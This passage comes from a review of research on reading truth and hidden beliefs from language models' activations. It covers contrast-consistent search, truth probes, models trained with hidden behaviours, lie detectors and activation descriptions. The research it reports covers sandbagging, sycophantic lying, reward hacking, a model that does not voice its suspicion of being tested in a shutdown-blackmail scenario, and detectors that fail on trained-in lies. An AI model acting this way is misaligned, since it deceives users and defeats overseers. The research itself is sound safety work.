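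Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Shed" would give both texts the same value and have a high consistency loss. The probe in the theorem responds to a combination of words, giving a high value to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may represent such a combination along its own direction. Normalization does not remove this combination because half of the "positive" texts end in "Shed" and half in "Banana", so they do not all share it.

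Real datasets are unlikely to have random nouns at the end of their prompts, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that included an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her view of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of T5 that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, this happened only when Alice repeated her view several times.

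In a subtler version, the task was to name the topic of a text, and Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. The prompt included earlier examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, but did well on other topics. This is the least secure of the three results, because two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers, as did the instruction-tuned T5, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

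### How much the loss contributes

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the direction along which a set of data varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the difference between the two normalized texts in each contrast pair and reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that if PCA on contrast pairs is about 97–98% as effective as CCS, then CCS's performance comes mostly from the pairs and very little from its special loss.

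Laurito and colleagues show that the two methods are less different than they look. Let x and y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, each with an average of zero after normalization. Then

variance of (x − y) = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of xy

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when x and y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favors directions similar to those CCS favors. But PCA is designed to find the direction of greatest variance, which need not correspond to truth.

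Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. Many of these were surprisingly accurate, scoring well above the 50% guaranteed by keeping the better of the two readings. CCS still beat them, but not by a huge margin, so comparing it with coin-flipping makes it look better than it is.

Roger also found that the trained probes often failed the consistency test that defines CCS. On questions outside the training set, their loss was sometimes higher than that of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything, which is 0.4² + (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.2. They often rated both texts in a pair as true, or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because the error on one text was usually smaller than the correct signal from the other, so the average still gave the right answer.

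Some findings support CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets did nearly as well as a separate probe for each, and probes with different starting weights ended up pointing in roughly the same direction. On ordinary questions that a model can answer, CCS finds something that tracks the right answers.

### Whose knowledge?

Burns had foreseen that CCS might find the wrong feature. In a post accompanying the paper, he hypothesized that a future model would represent only a few "truth-like" features, one of which would be whether a text is actually true. If so, CCS could find the candidates, and a little extra information would be enough to pick the right one.

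Roger tested whether there are only a few candidate directions by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy hardly fell over 20 rounds. With UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% to 91% when CCS could no longer use the first direction. Mixtures of these directions often work too, so Roger concluded that picking out the right one would take at least 20 bits of information (20 answers to yes-or-no questions). A commenter on the post objected that the directions may be near-copies of a single feature. If a model stored one number in 20 places with a little noise, for example, each place would give a good reading of that same number.

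Farquhar and colleagues expect many candidates for a different reason. A model can better predict text from the internet if it keeps track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so it would pass a consistency test as well as the model's own knowledge does. Stricter logical tests would not help much, because these beliefs can pass them too. ARC's human simulator is an example of the same problem.

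The main obstacle may be a missing piece of information rather than the number of candidates. Ten bits are enough to pick one candidate out of about a thousand, but ARC's questioner has no way to get the bit that distinguishes the model's knowledge from a well-informed human's beliefs.

The experiments with Alice do not prove that probes pick up a character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the explicit version may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. A more natural change of prompt also affected CCS. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, it was more accurate when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. This change should make no difference if the probe is reading a fixed store of knowledge.

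Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalization to keep planted distractions from misleading the probe. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair. Truth should largely cancel out of this average, since one text is true and the other false. "Banana" or "Shed" remains because it appears in both. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalize each cluster separately. Every "positive" text in the "Shed" cluster ends in "Shed", so subtracting those texts' average now removes the combination that misled the probe.

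On Mistral-7B, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's explicit opinion. It did not close the gap between the plain prompt and the Professor Smith prompt, on which CCS scored 66% and 76% before normalization and 65% and 76% after. A supervised probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the plain prompt had not removed the information. Laurito and colleagues say that their method cannot separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates, and they leave open whether the two differ.

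### From consistency to coherence

Later work has moved from the logic of single pairs to how well a whole set of answers fits together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for the set of true/false labels that the model itself finds most coherent. Burns is one of the authors. The score for a set of labels D is

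U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers show the model all the other examples with their labels and measure the probability it assigns to the remaining example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both marked "true", and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

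Unlike CCS, ICM uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so it recovers knowledge that an ordinary prompt fails to retrieve. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the untrained Llama model scored about 60% when prompted directly and 90.9% after ICM.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
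| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgements for Alpaca. The comparison with CCS is somewhat unequal because ICM retrains the whole model, while CCS fits only a linear probe.

One test comes close to ARC's situation. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. People were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, as good as training on the correct answers. The researchers could score the answers only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

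Logical consistency, the core of CCS, contributed less to ICM's results than mutual predictability did. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the best results often stayed the same, but the search was more likely to collapse into giving every example the same label, which nearly always happened on Alpaca. ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. When the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was better, ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

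*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats the search for it as a form of regularization, with the pretrained model as the prior. A pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that produced its training data, so answers that are jointly likely under the model should usually be good. This justification depends on the data, however, because where the errors in human writing are consistent with each other, the wrong answers may also be jointly likely.

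The main question is therefore still whether truth is the most salient concept in a dataset. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on data where it may not be. They did not run ICM, but included a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the prompt for a maths problem indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the task was to judge whether political claims were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

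CCS can also fail when its data contains unequal numbers of each answer, as *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed in 2023. Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers, which takes an answer key to arrange, so the paper argued that the method may not be truly unsupervised. If every "Yes" text is true, normalization should remove truth along with everything else those texts share. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS got worse when all the maths solutions in its training set were correct but, to their surprise, not when all of them were wrong.

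They also tried a task closer to real monitoring, detecting malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. No method trained on that data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models, but 0.67 with the smaller. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, the methods' predictions were about as confident on the politics as on the maths.

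Combining several probes, or adding some labeled easy examples, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods can fail without any visible sign. Someone who used one to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people would not notice might learn that the method had failed only after the harm was done.

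## Whether probes that separate true from false find what a model knows

A supervised probe avoids the main weakness of CCS, because its labels determine which feature it looks for. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark argued that a single direction in the activations is enough to separate them, and that a direction found with one set of statements also works on others.

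A probe that separates true statements from false ones shows that the model's activations contain information about truth, but not whether the model uses or believes that information.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements, which is a failure of coherence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced the problem to the choice of layer. They trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the plain sentences. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle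 layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence.

A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would correctly rate "Paris is in France" as true, but it would give "Paris is not in France" the same rating. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses with "not", and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 38% and 10% respectively at layer 7 and about equal at layer 12. In later layers, the direction unaffected by "not" had the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 in *Truth is Universal* (2024), and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. They may have measured the activations at a point where the model had only partly computed whether the sentence was true.

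The failure on negation shows that a near-perfect score on one kind of sentence can come from something other than a representation of truth, though models may still have one.

Even in late layers, probes trained on simpler statements did poorly on harder ones. One task listed five cities and claimed that exactly two of them were in Germany. At layer 25, a probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on this task, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not check how the models themselves would have answered. If a small model cannot work out a sum without writing out the steps, there is no knowledge for a probe to find, so some of these failures may be due to the model rather than the probe.

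The truth direction also changed with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. This counts against uniformity, the standard that truth should have one representation across contexts.

### What the wording gives away

A probe can also succeed because the text itself gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training classifiers on short runs of letters and words from each statement, with no access to the model. Their accuracy is a floor that a probe has to beat. Garg then calculates how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

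share of headroom = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor was near chance on most of the datasets, but it reached 0.97–0.99 on two that compare the sizes of numbers, so a good score on those two is little evidence about the model. Transfer between datasets is a better test, because wording learned on one rarely helps on another. When Garg trained the text classifiers on the number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, they scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the probes covered (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the range between floor and ceiling. For probes trained on plain and negated city sentences and tested on negated translations, the floor was 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96–0.99.

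Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class did much worse by this standard. They scored 0.94–0.98, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.92–0.98.

The transfer results are good evidence that activations contain information about truth that shallow features of the text do not explain. Garg did not test whether the model uses this information. The results also don't show whether the information is about truth or about what people believe to be true, because the two are the same for simple facts about cities and translations.

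### General and narrow directions

Some researchers had found truth directions that worked on almost every task, and others had found that each task had its own. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that both findings are right, because models contain general directions as well as narrow ones. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

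The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted a true statement as a lie because it broke that instruction.

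Both results are hard to interpret. A model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have been persuaded rather than lying. In the dishonest-person test, true statements are labeled "lie", so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0. A probe that tracked obedience to the instruction would score 1, so the score of 0.55 fits neither explanation.

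When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, it did well on all of it, including both kinds of lie. So a general direction exists, but the probes trained on one kind of statement had missed it. Finding it required examples of each kind of lie, and they warn that even a broadly trained probe may still miss a new kind.

They could predict how well a probe would transfer from the angle between its direction and that of a probe trained on the target data, provided they measured the angle in a particular way:

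similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b ÷ √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights, and Σ records how the test activations vary. Including Σ gives little weight to the thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely change. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, against 56% for the ordinary angle. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary angle, so their near-right angles may exaggerate how much the prompt changed the direction. (They did also find that probes transferred poorly between prompts in some layers.)

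Training a raw model to be a chat assistant seems to separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a smaller Llama model uses these directions. On 1,024 factual questions, they pushed the model's activations along each direction and measured how this changed the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Most of the narrow directions raised this ratio, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small and mostly reinforced answers the model already favoured, but they suggest that the direction most useful for detecting falsehood may be one the model does not use.

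### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models to give wrong answers that their activations could contradict, which none of the experiments above did. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained each of eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob".

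In the addition dataset, the model judges whether a sum is right. For Alice, "23 + 45 = 68" is true and "23 + 45 = 78" is false. For Bob it is the other way round, because Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's prompts, the two can differ. For Bob's prompt "23 + 45 = 68", a probe that tracks the correct answer gives "true", while one that tracks the model's upcoming output gives "false".

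To score the probes, they calculated the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the score, judged against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. A share of 0 means the probe predicts the truth no better than Bob's answers do, and a share of 1 means it does as well as one trained and tested on Alice's prompts.

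The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores). For addition alone, the share recovered was 92% in the first test and 81% in the harder one.

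CCS recovered 66% of the gap, and 54% on the harder questions. Its share fell to 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on everything, even though it needs no labels and so should, in principle, benefit from training directly on Bob's hard questions.

The layer mattered here too. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but some probes on later layers tracked what the model was about to output.

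Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, the approach ARC had turned to in 2022. They collected the probes' outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and measured how far each new case lay from its centre. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detectors were probably responding to the change in how the models answered, and not just to the name "Bob", because they did worse on the datasets where the models had barely learned to treat Bob differently.

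All this is strong evidence that the right answer is present in the model while it gives a wrong one, but the evidence that the model uses that answer is weaker. Mallen and colleagues reflected the model's activations across a probe's dividing plane, so that the probe classified true as false and false as true. The model's output changed most when the probe's direction came from subtracting the average "false" activation from the average "true" one. Ordinary supervised probes had much less effect, and the effects were small in the middle layers, where probes generalized best.

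The truth may also be easier to recover from a model that researchers have trained to have a quirk than from one that has learned a falsehood by itself. The obvious way to apply Bob's rule for addition is to work out the correct sum and then raise the first digit, whereas a model that has picked up a common misconception from its training data may never compute the truth. The quirky model also practised giving the correct answers, as Alice, during the same training. Mallen and colleagues changed the models as little as possible. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's share on the harder questions fell from 76% to 69%.

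They acknowledge a more serious limit. A model might behave like ARC's human simulator in every context, which would leave no "Alice" prompts for training an honest probe.

It is also unclear whether the quirky models believe Alice's answers. Many of the prompts ask what a character thinks, and a model can represent the right answer to answer such a prompt without believing it.

### Models with verified hidden beliefs

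Cooney designed the 13 models in *"Did you lie?"* to settle that question. They cover seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English, and treating every user as a woman. Cooney first described each behaviour to the model in a prompt and collected its responses, including its written reasoning. Cooney then trained the model on those responses so that it showed the behaviour without the prompt.

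Cooney tested whether the beliefs carried over to requests that depend on them only indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective shows the speaker's gender. Models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Cywiński and colleagues' original model for a female user assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on this test, so its belief was less settled than it had appeared from their own questions.

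Cooney then compared four lie detectors. Three of them use the model's activations or output probabilities:

| Detector | What it uses | Lies told on instruction | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

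The numbers are median balanced accuracies, which average the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance. Cooney tested four detectors on instructed lies in 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. Cooney tested only the two Qwen models on trained-in lies, so the results don't show whether the trend holds for trained-in lies too.

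Part of the drop comes from the detectors' thresholds. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it usually scored lies above honest answers. But Cooney had set its threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers.

Training did not always cause the failure. When Cooney instructed an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already performed near chance. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, so its decline on the trained models probably comes from the training.

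The fourth detector was another language model that read the whole transcript, including the written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score is partly due to the belief check, which favoured beliefs stated in the reasoning.

Any experiment of this kind can include only lies that at least one method can catch, because a researcher needs some way of detecting a hidden belief to prove that the model holds it. The probes did badly even with that advantage. A probe that finds information about truth in a model's activations may therefore fail to tell whether the model believes what it is saying.

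### Activations in words

A probe answers only the question its designer thought to ask. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has developed a method that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbalizer receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate:

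share of variation explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude, which brings the share to 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8. In some early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. But the summaries may introduce a bias, because the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read.

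Researchers used text descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to look for signs that it suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of coding tests that checked for destructive actions, although the model never said it was suspicious. The signs also appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

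Nobody can directly check whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signs of suspicion changed when they should. They compared tests with real use. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the signs became more or less frequent accordingly. When they rewrote test questions to look more natural, the signs became rarer or stayed level, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

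These checks support the claim that the information is present, but they do not show how strongly the model believes it. A rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it is being tested. The measure can also miss suspicions. On the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

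A different experiment provides evidence that the model uses the information a description reports. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of its activations to say that even numbers led to a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn the edit back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. Because the edit concerned only the reward, it seems to have changed how the model understood the situation. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

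The method also helped an AI auditor find the hidden motive of a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. According to Anthropic, without access to the data used to implant the motive, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The descriptions often contain errors. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another had the correct subject, Korean historical records, but included a source that was not mentioned in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable.

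They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could compare with the original. They had nothing comparable for checking claims about what the model is thinking, and the verbalizer, itself a full language model, might infer a plausible thought that the activations do not contain. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers searched its training data and found foreign-language answers paired with questions translated into English.
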